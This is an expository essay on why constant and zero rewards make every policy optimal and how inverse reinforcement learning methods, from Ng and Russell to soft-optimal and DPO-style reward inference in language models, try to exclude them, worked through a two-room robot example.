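Changing the rewards for an action's possible outcomes doesn't affect which policies are optimal if the average reward stays the same. Suppose that half of all attempts to leave Left fail because the door jams. A reward of 1 for getting through, −1 for getting stuck and 0 for everything else is trivial, since each attempt earns 0 on average. If someone repairs the door, every attempt earns 1, and the same reward is no longer trivial. Rewards for impossible outcomes can also take any value. The reward for landing in Right after choosing to stay in Left could be a million, because the robot would never receive it.

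In the two rooms with deterministic moves, a reward on state-action pairs makes every policy optimal only if it comes from potential shaping. We can choose the two rewards for staying freely, and they determine the two rewards for switching. If staying gives x in Left and y in Right, switching must give 10x − 9y in Left and 10y − 9x in Right. Setting x = −0.1 and y = 0 gives the switching rewards of −1 and 0.9 in the loan example, and setting x = y = 1 gives the constant reward. If we picked all four rewards at random from a continuous range, the probability that every policy is optimal would be zero.

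If the reward can depend only on the present room, staying and switching must earn the same reward in each room, so x = 10x − 9y and therefore x = y. Constant rewards are then the only trivial ones, so a trivial reward that isn't constant must distinguish between actions or outcomes.

### Indifference permits everything and explains nothing

An agent with a trivial reward is indifferent between all its policies, so the reward gives it no reason to choose one over another. Every policy is optimal for it, just as any affordable purchase is optimal for a consumer whose utility is constant.

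Suppose a program computes the value of each action and picks the one with the highest value, breaking ties in favor of the action that comes first in its list. Under a constant reward, every comparison is a tie, so the robot is Sitter if the list is "stay, switch" and Pacer if it is "switch, stay". The reward is the same in both cases, so the order of the list explains the pacing.

Because every policy is optimal under a constant reward, no behaviour can count as evidence against one, and inverse reinforcement learning has to deal with this problem. Pacer's indicator reward does rule out some behaviour, but only because it contains a copy of Pacer's policy. A constant reward contains no such copy and can't be used to predict what the robot will do.

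Theorems about rewards often need an exception for trivial ones. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* considers agents that care only about the final state. It calls the case trivial when all final states have the same value, and proves that some policies are optimal only in that case. Skalse, Howe and colleagues make a similar exception in their work on reward hacking, where an agent raises its score on one reward while doing worse on another. As Skalse and Abate summarise the result, if no change of policy can improve one reward while making the other worse, then the two rewards rank all policies identically or at least one is trivial. A trivial reward never conflicts with another reward, because no change of policy can lower it.

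Calling an agent indifferent does tell us something about what it would do if the reward changed. People who are indifferent between two routes to work, for example, will switch for a small payment. Suppose we add a bonus of 0.01 for every step that ends in Right. A maximiser whose reward was constant now has a unique optimal policy, Go-Right. A maximiser of Pacer's indicator reward keeps pacing, because each pacing step earns 1. Before the bonus, both robots might have paced in the same way, so a record of their pacing could not have shown which of them was indifferent.

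## The zero reward in inverse reinforcement learning

Zero is the only constant reward that makes every policy optimal even when the agent can end the process. Because it fits any behavior, it is a permanent difficulty for inverse reinforcement learning.

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, posed the problem of observing an agent and working out which reward it is maximising. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), he thought the answer might provide computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. LessWrong's summary of his motives adds that a machine could use the inferred reward when learning a task from a demonstration.

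Although copying the policy would be simpler, even a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy unusable, according to the survey, while the reward stays the same. If someone crosses the robot's wires again, swapping the effects of stay and switch, an observer who has copied Go-Left's choices will send the robot to Right, but one who has inferred a reward for being in Left can work out the new choices. However, Go-Left's indicator reward fits the original behaviour just as well, and it only reproduces the copied policy. The advantage over copying therefore depends on which of the fitting rewards the observer picks.

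Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing that the problem has no unique answer, even given perfect information about optimal behaviour.

### Ng and Russell's condition

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out exactly which rewards make a known policy optimal. In the basic case, there are finitely many states, the policy π is deterministic, and the reward R(s) depends only on the state, so R is a list with one number for each state.

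Their condition uses a matrix P_a for each action a. The matrix has a row for each state the agent may be in and a column for each state it may move to, and its entries are the probabilities of those moves. The matrix P_π describes the moves under the policy. It takes each row from the matrix of the action that the policy chooses in that state. These are the rows for the two rooms, where each bracket gives the probability of landing in Left and then the probability of landing in Right:

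| From | P_stay | P_switch | P_π for Go-Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Right | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of the next state, so V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives

V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The inverse equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so each of its entries is the discounted number of steps that the agent spends in one state after starting in another. Under Go-Left, a robot that starts in Left spends 10 discounted steps in Left and none in Right. If it starts in Right, it spends 1 step there and 9 in Left. Therefore

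V(Left) = 10R(Left) and V(Right) = 9R(Left) + R(Right).

A policy is optimal exactly when the agent can't gain by taking a different action once and then going back to the policy. The reward R(s) is the same whichever action the agent takes, so only the value of the next state matters. The lecture slides by Oh, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the proof in this way. The condition is P_πV ≥ P_aV for every action a, and substituting the formula for V gives the theorem:

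(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The inequality must hold in every row. Multiplying the rewards by the inverse turns them into long-run values, and multiplying by P_π − P_a then compares where the policy's action leads with where a leads.

Go-Left and "stay" differ only in Right, where the condition is V(Left) ≥ V(Right). Go-Left and "switch" differ only in Left, and the condition there is the same. Since V(Left) − V(Right) = R(Left) − R(Right), the theorem reduces to

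R(Left) ≥ R(Right).

On a graph with R(Left) on one axis and R(Right) on the other, these rewards fill half the plane, and the zero reward lies on its edge.

The zero reward always satisfies the theorem's inequality, because any matrix times a vector of zeros gives zeros, and 0 ≥ 0. The rewards that satisfy it form a cone with its tip at zero, since multiplying any of them by a positive number gives another.

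The condition still rules out a good deal, as the four policies show:

| Policy | Rewards on rooms that make it optimal |
|---|---|
| Go-Left | R(Left) ≥ R(Right) |
| Go-Right | R(Right) ≥ R(Left) |
| Sitter | R(Left) = R(Right) |
| Pacer | R(Left) = R(Right) |

Suppose an observer knows that the robot behaves optimally and that its reward depends only on the room. If the robot is Sitter or Pacer, the observer can conclude that the reward is constant. No behaviour would let the observer conclude that the reward is not constant.

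### Choosing one reward from many

Requiring the observed policy to be uniquely optimal rules out the zero reward. For Go-Left, the condition becomes R(Left) > R(Right), which zero does not satisfy. But rewards arbitrarily close to zero still can, which Ng and Russell saw as a weakness, according to a blog post titled *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a reward of 0.001 in Left and 0 in Right satisfies the condition.

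Their own remedy selects one reward by two further preferences, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. The observed action should beat the next-best action by a wide margin, and the rewards should be small. Among the rewards that satisfy the theorem, the method maximises

(sum over states of the margin over the next-best action) − λ × (sum over states of |R(s)|).

Here λ is a penalty weight that the user chooses. The method also needs a limit on the size of each reward, since otherwise doubling all the rewards would double the objective.

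In the two rooms, Go-Left's margin is R(Left) − R(Right) in each room. If the rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the objective is

2(R(Left) − R(Right)) − λ(|R(Left)| + |R(Right)|).

Raising R(Left) from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the margins and λ to the penalty, and so does lowering R(Right) from 0 to −1. When λ is below 2, both changes increase the objective, so the method picks 1 for Left and −1 for Right. When λ is above 2, both changes decrease it, so the method picks zero for both. When λ is exactly 2, every reward with R(Left) between 0 and 1 and R(Right) between −1 and 0 ties with zero. Increasing λ therefore does not shrink the reward gradually, but switches it from 1 and −1 to zero once λ passes 2.

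For Pacer, the method selects the zero reward however small the penalty is. The only candidates are constant rewards, and every margin is 0 under them, so the choice depends only on the penalty. The method therefore doesn't attribute to Pacer a preference between the rooms that is absent from its behaviour. If the reward could also depend on the action, Pacer's indicator reward would be among the candidates.

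Ng and Russell also considered observers who see only sample runs. Here the reward is a weighted sum of chosen features of the state, such as a car's average speed. The algorithm keeps a list of other policies and looks for weights under which the demonstrator gets much more reward than they do. It then computes the best policy for the new reward, adds it to the list and repeats. When all the weights are zero, every policy gets the same reward, so the algorithm drops zero weights as soon as it finds others that put the demonstrator ahead.

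They tried their algorithms on a grid world, a continuous version of the grid, and the mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The Gradient shows that the estimated reward became simpler as the penalty weight grew. One of their grid rewards was zero on every square but one. The test with this reward suited the penalty, because penalising the sum of absolute values favours rewards that are zero in most states. It gives much less reason to trust the method when an agent's reward is spread over many states.

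The user also has to choose λ. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) attribute one approach to Ng and Russell, which is to choose a large value just below the point where the recovered reward becomes zero. In Amin and Singh's mazes, the rewards began to collapse to zero at about λ = 1, so they used 0.5. This is a sensible way to get an informative answer, but it assumes in advance that the agent isn't indifferent.

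### Watching the agent in other environments

Ng and Russell's remedy is to pick one reward from the set of fitting rewards. Amin and Singh try to shrink the set by watching the same agent in several environments. They first separate two reasons why behaviour fails to identify a reward.

They call one kind of unidentifiability *representational*. It includes the freedom to rescale a reward or add a constant to it, neither of which changes any choice in a process that never ends. To remove this freedom, they subtract the smallest reward from all the rewards and divide by the range, so (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). All constant rewards become zero. They also classify the fact that the zero reward fits all behavior as representational.

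*Experimental unidentifiability* is the ambiguity that remains when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any the observer has seen. In one example maze, the agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may have a smaller reward, with the agent passing through it when that adds no steps. A maze with different walls shows that y is rewarding. Another shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

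The two-room example is too simple for this to matter. After rescaling, the only rewards on the rooms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and zero. Go-Left rules out (0, 1), so the robot either prefers Left or is indifferent, and no further environment can distinguish the two.

Adding a third room, Middle, gives the experimenter a reward to measure. Suppose the experimenter knows that Left is the best room and Right the worst, and sets their rewards at 1 and 0. In Middle, the robot can stay forever or take a gamble that sends it to Left or Right for good. If it accepts a gamble with even odds, the reward in Middle is at most 0.5. The next gamble can then offer Left with probability 0.25, the midpoint of the remaining range. Each choice halves the range, so seven choices narrow it to a width below 0.01.

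An experimenter who can redesign the environment freely can run such gambles in every room at once. The experimenter finds the best and worst rooms with a knockout tournament, in which the robot chooses between pairs of rooms. For a hundred rooms, it takes about seven environments to find the best, seven to find the worst, and seven more to measure all the rest to within 0.01. In general, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

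Amin and Singh also tested a weaker experimenter who could only add walls to a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They measured the largest error on any square. Ng and Russell's method, applied to a single maze, had an error above 5 even with the best combination of maze and penalty. An adaptive method, which chose each maze to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible, had an error of about 0.27 after 25 mazes. The better of two methods that chose mazes at random had an error of about 0.97 after 25 mazes, a level the adaptive method reached after 16.

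These results assume that the reward depends only on the state. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a reward can also depend on where each move lands, fitting it to behaviour in one environment may provide no information about another. Wherever an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, the average fitted reward for that action can be any amount. Crossing the robot's wires changes all of these probabilities.

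Even unlimited experiments can't rule out the zero reward. An agent with zero reward might make the same choices in every maze as an agent with a reward for reaching x, so an algorithm that always identified the first agent's reward correctly would get the second's wrong. Amin and Singh therefore require the algorithm to find the true reward, up to scale and an added constant, only when that reward isn't constant. If it is constant, the algorithm may output anything.

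Walking to the same square in 25 mazes is good evidence that an agent isn't indifferent, if indifferent agents choose at random. An agent that tossed a coin for each of twenty choices between two actions would have about a one in a million chance of matching a given goal every time. But optimality alone doesn't require an indifferent agent to choose at random. It could be a program that always takes the first action on its list.

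Amin, Jiang and Singh followed this up in 2017 with an agent that acts for a person over a sequence of tasks. The agent tries to surprise the person in as few tasks as possible, and after each surprise the person demonstrates what they would have done. The agent can do well by this standard without finding the exact reward.

### When the agent takes every optimal action

Skalse and colleagues study what an observer can infer from a "maximally supportive" policy, which gives some probability to every optimal action. If the observer knows that the agent follows such a policy, they can infer that any action it never takes is worse than the ones it does take.

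They prove that such a policy reveals nothing about the reward except which actions are optimal in each state. They also prove that a reward remains possible exactly when each state s can be given a number Ψ(s) that meets two conditions. Each action the agent sometimes takes in s must have an average reward equal to Ψ(s) minus γ times the average Ψ of the next state. Every other action must have an average reward below the value this formula gives for it. Ψ(s) is then the value of state s under that reward.

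For Go-Left, with rewards on state-action pairs, the recipe gives these results:

| Ψ(Left), Ψ(Right) | Stay in Left | Switch in Right | Switch in Left | Stay in Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | below 0 | below 0 |
| 10, 10 | 1 | 1 | below 1 | below 1 |
| 10, 9 | 1 | 0 | below 1.9 | below 0.9 |
| 0, 10 | 0 | 10 | below −9 | below 1 |

The penalty for each deviation fits the first row, and the indicator reward fits the second. The third row includes a reward of 1 for staying in Left and 0 for everything else. The last row looks more like an aversion to Right, with a reward of 10 for leaving it and a penalty of more than 9 for entering it. All of these rewards make Go-Left uniquely optimal.

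The zero reward does not fit Go-Left, because a maximally supportive robot with zero reward would sometimes switch in Left. For rewards that depend only on the room, the condition becomes R(Left) > R(Right), the same as requiring Go-Left to be uniquely optimal. Rewards very close to zero can still satisfy it. Excluding zero also depends on an assumption about how the agent handles ties, which an observer can't check without knowing the reward. Sitter can't satisfy this assumption for any reward on rooms, because only constant rewards make it optimal, and a maximally supportive robot would then sometimes switch.

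An observer who sees only runs learns less, because an optimal policy may never visit some states. Suppose the robot always starts in Left and stays there. Staying in Right could then be worth 1 per step, or 10 in all, provided that switching from Left carries a penalty of more than 9. In Skalse and colleagues' version of the theorem for runs, rewards in unvisited states can vary almost freely, as long as the moves that lead there remain unattractive.

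### Feasible reward sets

More recent theory often takes the whole set of rewards that fit the observed behaviour as the answer. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) traces this approach to 2021 work by Metelli and colleagues, who named this set the feasible reward set. It contains every reward that makes the observed policy optimal, including the agent's true reward. The set accurately describes what the behaviour shows, but it always includes the zero reward.

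Sometimes the set contains only the zero reward. Lazzati and colleagues construct such a case to show how hard the set can be to learn. In the rooms example, the robot makes a single move, and the observer assumes that switching earns the same reward θ in every room, with θ between −1 and 1, while staying earns 0. If the robot switches in every room, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If it switches in some rooms and stays in others, θ must be 0. An observer who has seen the robot switch in 999 of 1,000 rooms still can't tell which case holds. Any algorithm that reliably learns the set may therefore need at least one observation per state, which is impractical when there are very many states.

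One proposal is to grade rewards instead of accepting or rejecting them. A reward's "non-compatibility" is the difference between the best possible return under that reward and the return of the observed policy. Suppose a person chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup has a non-compatibility of 0.01. A reward of 0 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup has a non-compatibility of 1. Neither is in the feasible set, but the first better describes someone who picks muffins.

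This approach does not try to exclude the zero reward, which has a perfect score of 0. Shrinking a reward also lowers its score. If the cake's reward in the bad example drops from 1 to 0.01, the non-compatibility falls to 0.01, though the muffin is still no better than the soup. The method can therefore test rewards proposed for other reasons, but it can't find the agent's reward by searching for the best score.

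In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) aim to predict how an agent would behave in a new environment. They restrict the feasible set so that an average exists, then average over it. The zero reward belongs to the set, but as a single point it has no weight in the average.

Lazzati and Metelli show that a common way of limiting rewards, letting each vary between −1 and 1 and treating all combinations as equally likely, can favour some policies over others. If we draw the four state-action rewards this way in the two-room example, Go-Left and Go-Right are each optimal about 34 per cent of the time and Pacer 29 per cent, but Sitter only 3 per cent. Sitter is rarely optimal because even a small difference between the rewards for staying makes it worth moving to the better room for good. Lazzati and Metelli instead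 limit the values of the states and the losses from inferior actions, in a way that gives every deterministic policy the same share.

The average is then the policy's indicator reward, up to rescaling and an added constant. The recipe from Skalse and colleagues shows why. The possible values Ψ are spread evenly around 0, so their contributions cancel in the average. This leaves the observed action with an average reward of 0 and every other action with the same negative average reward, which is the penalty for deviating.

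Averaging over every reward function that fits the demonstrations therefore leads back to the demonstrated policy. Lazzati and Metelli ran simulations in a 10 × 10 grid in which the new environment reversed the arrow actions, so that "left" moved the agent right. The policy computed from the average reward mostly repeated the demonstrated actions, even though they now led elsewhere. Averaging may be a reasonable hedge when nothing else is known, but it gives up the advantage an inferred reward was supposed to have over a copied policy.

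*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that anyone behaves optimally. The method uses several imperfect demonstrators and assumes a limit on how far each falls short of the best possible return. Each demonstrator rules out some rewards, and the method keeps the rewards that none of them rules out. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set.

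Kim and colleagues exclude the zero reward by requiring rewards to be nonnegative and add up to 1. A constant reward still meets these conditions, and in the two rooms it gives 1/4 to each state-action pair. Every demonstrator is optimal under it, so no demonstrator can rule it out. To avoid choosing it, Kim and colleagues pick the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest lead over a baseline policy known, or assumed, to be much worse, since that lead is 0 under a constant reward.

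The choice of baseline can determine which reward the method selects, even when the demonstrated behaviour is the same. Suppose the only demonstrator is Pacer, known to be optimal, and a coin toss picks the starting room. If the baseline is Go-Left, the method selects a reward only for switching out of Left, and if the baseline is Go-Right, it selects a reward only for switching out of Right.

Kim and colleagues tested the method in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best return under the inferred reward. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with twenty, while a standard method that fits a probabilistic model of behaviour stayed near 0.55 throughout. However, a constant reward would have had a shortfall of exactly 0, so this measure can detect a reward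 that favours the wrong policies but not one that favours none.

### Rewards inferred from language models

Developers adjust many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce responses that score well on a reward learned from people's judgements. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes the opacity of this learned reward as a safety problem and points to inverse reinforcement learning as a way to probe it.

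*IR³* (2026) infers a reward by comparing a model before and after this training. It assumes that training multiplied the probability of each response by a factor proportional to the exponential of its reward. If the original model gave two answers equally often and the trained model gives them 90 and 10 per cent of the time, their rewards differ by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. To estimate the rewards, the method mixes one response from the trained model with several from the original and trains a network to identify the trained model's response.

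A zero reward would mean that training had changed nothing, in which case the network could only guess. So zero doesn't fit if the models before and after training differ. The assumption about how reward changes behaviour rules it out, and methods of this kind need separate treatment. The method would return a nonzero reward even if something else had caused the change. *IR³* acknowledges that several rewards can produce the same policy.

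Kim and colleagues applied their method to a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls for the others. The researchers tested whether the inferred reward ranked a perfect response above one with at most a single error. It did so 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The standard method averaged 32 per cent. A constant reward would score 50 per cent, so this test, unlike the grid experiment, can distinguish a useful reward from an uninformative one. The standard method scored below 50 per cent because it learned to favour what the demonstrators usually did, and they were usually wrong.

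### Three rewards for one policy

Go-Left shows how much the inferred reward depends on the criterion for choosing it. Suppose the observer knows what the robot does in both rooms, and a coin toss picks the starting room. Suppose also that the baseline for Kim and colleagues' method is a robot that tosses a coin before every move. The table gives the reward each method selects and what a robot maximising that reward would do after someone crossed its wires.

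| Method | Reward selected for Go-Left | Best choices with crossed wires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, λ below 2 | 1 in Left, −1 in Right | Switch in Left, stay in Right | Settles in Left |
| Lazzati and Metelli | 1 for staying in Left or switching in Right | Stay in Left, switch in Right | Settles in Right |
| Kim and colleagues | 1 for staying in Left | Always stay | Moves back and forth for ever |

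The robot in the last row gets a reward for choosing stay in Left, but that choice now moves it to Right, so it has to return to Left before it can get the reward again.

All three rewards make Go-Left uniquely optimal while the wires are intact, so watching the robot for longer in the original rooms could not favour one over another. The choice among them depends on whether one prefers wide margins, the average of the set, or a large lead over a baseline. Each preference is defensible, but none is evidence about this robot. Crossing the wires and watching the robot would provide some evidence, because at most one of the three predictions could be right, although a robot with zero reward could match any of them.

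## Policies that choose at random, and rewards read from their probabilities

*IR³* could exclude the zero reward because it assumed that a reward shifts an agent's probabilities instead of picking out one best action. That assumption matters most for policies that randomise, where the indicator reward doesn't work.

A robot called Ditherer switches with probability 0.8 in either room and otherwise stays. Everitt and colleagues' formula sets the reward for an action to the probability that the policy takes it, so here the reward would be 0.8 for switching and 0.2 for staying. Ditherer's average reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 per step, or 6.8 in total. Pacer's total is 8, so the reward built from Ditherer's policy makes a different policy optimal.

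Only a trivial reward avoids this. The value of a policy in a room is the average of the values of its actions there, weighted by their probabilities. If one of those actions were worse than another, moving some probability to the better one would raise the average. An optimal policy can therefore mix only actions that tie for best. Ditherer uses both actions in both rooms, so for it to be optimal, the two actions must tie in each room, which makes every policy optimal. The same is true of any policy with *full support* (one that gives every action nonzero probability in every state).

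A policy that randomises in only some states can be optimal for a nontrivial reward. If the robot always stays in Left and tosses a coin in Right, a penalty of 1 for switching out of Left makes this policy optimal, tied with Sitter and Go-Left. The tie is unavoidable, because whenever mixing actions is optimal, always choosing any one of them is also optimal.

### A bonus for randomness

The usual remedy changes the definition of optimal. At each step the agent receives its reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable, and a policy is *soft-optimal* if it maximises the expected sum

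E[Σ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ) − λ log π(aₜ | sₜ))].

The logarithm is natural, and λ is a positive number that sets the size of the bonus. The policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, is the average of −log π over its choices. Entropy is 0 for a robot that always does the same thing, 0.50 for Ditherer and 0.69 for a robot that chooses by tossing a coin.

Cao and colleagues show that the soft-optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the reward for the action plus the discounted soft value of what follows. Every action therefore has a positive probability, which changes smoothly as the reward changes. Without the entropy bonus, an agent typically uses one action per state and switches abruptly to another when the reward passes a threshold.

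Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the bonus is useful in practice because it lets an algorithm treat human demonstrators' mistakes as random lapses. Suppose a robot switches 95 per cent of the time in both rooms. Without the bonus, only trivial rewards make this policy optimal. With λ = 1, making the reward for switching log 19 (about 2.9) higher than the reward for staying produces exactly these odds, so the robot's lapses measure how strongly it favours switching.

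There is now a construction for every policy with full support. Pay the agent

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s).

If the agent follows some policy p, its reward and bonus at each step add up to λ(log π(a | s) − log p(a | s)). Averaged over p's choices, this sum is −λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from π, which measures how far p's probabilities are from π's. The divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two are the same. Following π therefore gives a total of 0, and any policy that differs from π in a reachable state gets less, so π is uniquely soft-optimal.

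With λ = 1, Ditherer's reward is log 0.8, or −0.22, for switching and log 0.2, or −1.61, for staying.

| Policy | Average reward per step | Bonus per step | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditherer | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Switches with probability 0.7 | −0.64 | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| Pacer | −0.22 | 0 | −2.23 |
| Tosses a coin | −0.92 | 0.69 | −2.23 |
| Sitter | −1.61 | 0 | −16.09 |

Pacer has the best reward in the table, and only the bonus puts Ditherer ahead of it.

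The same proof works if the policy depends on the history or if episodes end. Because π receives an average reward of exactly 0 at every step, it reaches the maximum of 0 however long an episode lasts, as it did with the penalty for each deviation.

The proof needs full support (every action has positive probability) because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. No finite reward makes Pacer soft-optimal, since Pacer never stays and a soft-optimal robot stays with positive probability. With the bonus, Ditherer can be uniquely optimal but Pacer can't, which is the reverse of ordinary optimality.

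The zero reward also no longer makes every policy optimal. The agent now maximises entropy alone, so in the two rooms it must toss a fair coin at every step, for a soft value of 6.93. Every other trivial reward gives the same result, because it adds the same amount to the return of every policy. Observing Ditherer therefore rules out indifference. But being soft-optimal for some reward is still a weak condition, because each policy with full support has a reward for which it is the only soft-optimal policy.

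Zero reward no longer makes the robot indifferent to ending the episode, either. If the robot can also leave, and leaving ends the bonuses, it chooses to leave only about once in a thousand steps, because it keeps collecting the bonus while it stays in the rooms.

### All the rewards that fit

Cao and colleagues give a formula for every reward on state-action pairs that makes a known policy soft-optimal. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Then exactly one reward makes π soft-optimal with v as its soft value:

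R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state).

The policy provides no information about v. Counting shows why there is this much freedom. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknown. In the two rooms, two numbers are known and two are free. Here are three of the rewards that fit Ditherer:

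| v(Left), v(Right) | Stay in Left | Switch from Left | Switch from Right | Stay in Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 10, 10 | −0.61 | 0.78 | 0.78 | −0.61 |
| 10, 0 | −0.61 | 9.78 | −9.22 | −1.61 |

The reward in the last row looks like a strong dislike of Left, with a large reward for leaving it and a large penalty for entering. The reward in the first row favours neither room. A robot with either reward switches 80 per cent of the time.

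The recipe from Skalse and colleagues for ordinary optimal policies also had a free number for each state, but it only required the rejected actions to have rewards below some limit. Here the formula fixes the reward for every action once v is chosen, because the probabilities show how far each action falls short. The reward's scale also matters. Doubling Ditherer's reward changes its odds of switching from 4:1 to 16:1. Doubling λ as well would restore the original behaviour, so an observer can measure the reward's scale only relative to λ.

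Skalse and colleagues prove a matching theorem for a second model of noisy choice. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent calculates the value of each action assuming it will act optimally afterwards, then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where a higher β means less noise. A soft-optimal agent, by contrast, allows for its own future randomness and the bonuses that come with it. In both cases, if β or λ is known, the policy determines the reward up to the addition of a trivial reward. An observer can therefore distinguish a trivial reward from a reward for switching, but cannot tell whether someone has added a trivial reward to the reward for switching.

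The observer must still know which model applies, though it makes no difference for Ditherer. With β = 1, the Boltzmann-rational model fits Ditherer with a reward of 0 for switching and −1.39 for staying, and this reward is the log-probability reward plus a constant. If the robot switched 80 per cent of the time in Left but 50 per cent of the time in Right, the two models would give rewards that differ by more than a trivial reward, because the soft-optimal agent would collect a larger bonus in Right.

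### What a second environment can settle

Changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5 distinguishes the third reward in the table from the first two. A soft-optimal robot with the first or second reward would still switch 80 per cent of the time in both rooms. With the third, it would switch 99 per cent of the time from Left and 12 per cent from Right. At 0.9, the prospect of a large penalty for returning balanced the reward for leaving Left. At 0.5, that future penalty counts for less, so it no longer balances the reward.

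Cao and colleagues prove a general version, in which an observer knows the soft-optimal policies of two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each policy yields a formula for the reward with its own free function, v or ṽ. Setting the formulas equal for each state-action pair gives nk equations in the 2n unknown values of v and ṽ. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which cannot be inferred from any choices.

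"Enough" has an exact meaning. The two environments are *value-distinguishing* if the equation

w(s) − γ × (average of w over the next state) = w̃(s) − γ̃ × (average of w̃ over the next state),

required for every state and action, has no solutions in which both w and w̃ vary between states. The averages on the right use the second environment's transitions. The two rooms pass this test for any two different discount factors, and also for normal and crossed wires at 0.9. For the wires, the comparison works only if the reward doesn't depend on where the robot lands.

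Their numerical example has 10 states, 5 actions, and randomly generated rewards and transitions. They gave an algorithm the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95 and started it from six random points. Each run found a reward that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but was not the true reward. After they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, all six runs came close to the true reward, up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large. Because the algorithm had the exact policy and transitions, a shortage of data did not cause the failure with one policy.

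A deadline can replace a second discount factor. At the last step, a robot's choice depends only on the immediate reward and any final reward, while one step earlier it also depends on where the robot will be next. Comparing its action probabilities at the two steps shows how much it values each room. By a condition that Cao and colleagues derive, two-step episodes are enough in the two-room example if the observer knows the final reward.

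The theorem also allows that no reward fits both policies. For every reward that fits Ditherer at a discount factor of 0.9, the odds of switching in the two rooms at a discount factor of 0.5 must multiply to 16. The first reward gives 4 × 4, and the third gives about 116 × 0.138. If the robot switched with probability 0.5 in both rooms at the lower discount factor, the product would be 1, and no single reward could explain its behaviour at both discount factors. Although every policy with full support is soft-optimal for some reward, two such policies may have no reward in common, so the claim that a robot keeps one reward across two environments can be false.

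### Language models and the reference model

A language model is a policy with full support, or nearly so. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible answer y. When developers train one to score well on a reward, they usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the model as it was before this training. The objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β × (divergence of the model from the reference model).

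The entropy bonus pays an agent for staying close to a coin toss, and this penalty does the same with the reference model in place of the coin. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the optimum:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The construction also works in reverse. Take any model π that gives some probability to exactly the same answers as the reference model, and define

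r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)).

For any model p, the reference terms cancel, and the objective equals −β times the divergence of p from π. So π is the unique optimum, by the same proof as for Ditherer. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the same cancellation to show that its training target is a unique maximum.

Rafailov and colleagues turned the identity into a training method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Reinforcement learning from human feedback had needed a separate reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. They instead replaced the reward with the log-ratio in the model of people's choices. The unknown Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels, and the developer can train the language model directly on the choices.

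The log-ratio depends as much on the reference as on the model. Suppose a model gives answer A 90 per cent of the time and answer B 10 per cent.

| Reference model's probabilities for A and B | Implied reward |
|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | A is higher by 2.2β |
| 90%, 10% | A and B are equal |
| 99%, 1% | B is higher by 2.4β |

The model is the unique optimum in all three cases. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) states the identity for any reference with full support, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer one row over another. If a developer actually started from a 99/1 model and trained it with this penalty, the last row describes what the training rewarded. Without such a training history, the choice of reference is a convention.

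### Using a model's probabilities as a reward

Several recent methods read a reward from a model that nobody trained on a reward. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, start from ordinary next-token prediction, in which a model learns to continue text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They treat the scores that the model converts into probabilities as soft values Q, and obtain what they call the endogenous reward:

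r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(next s).
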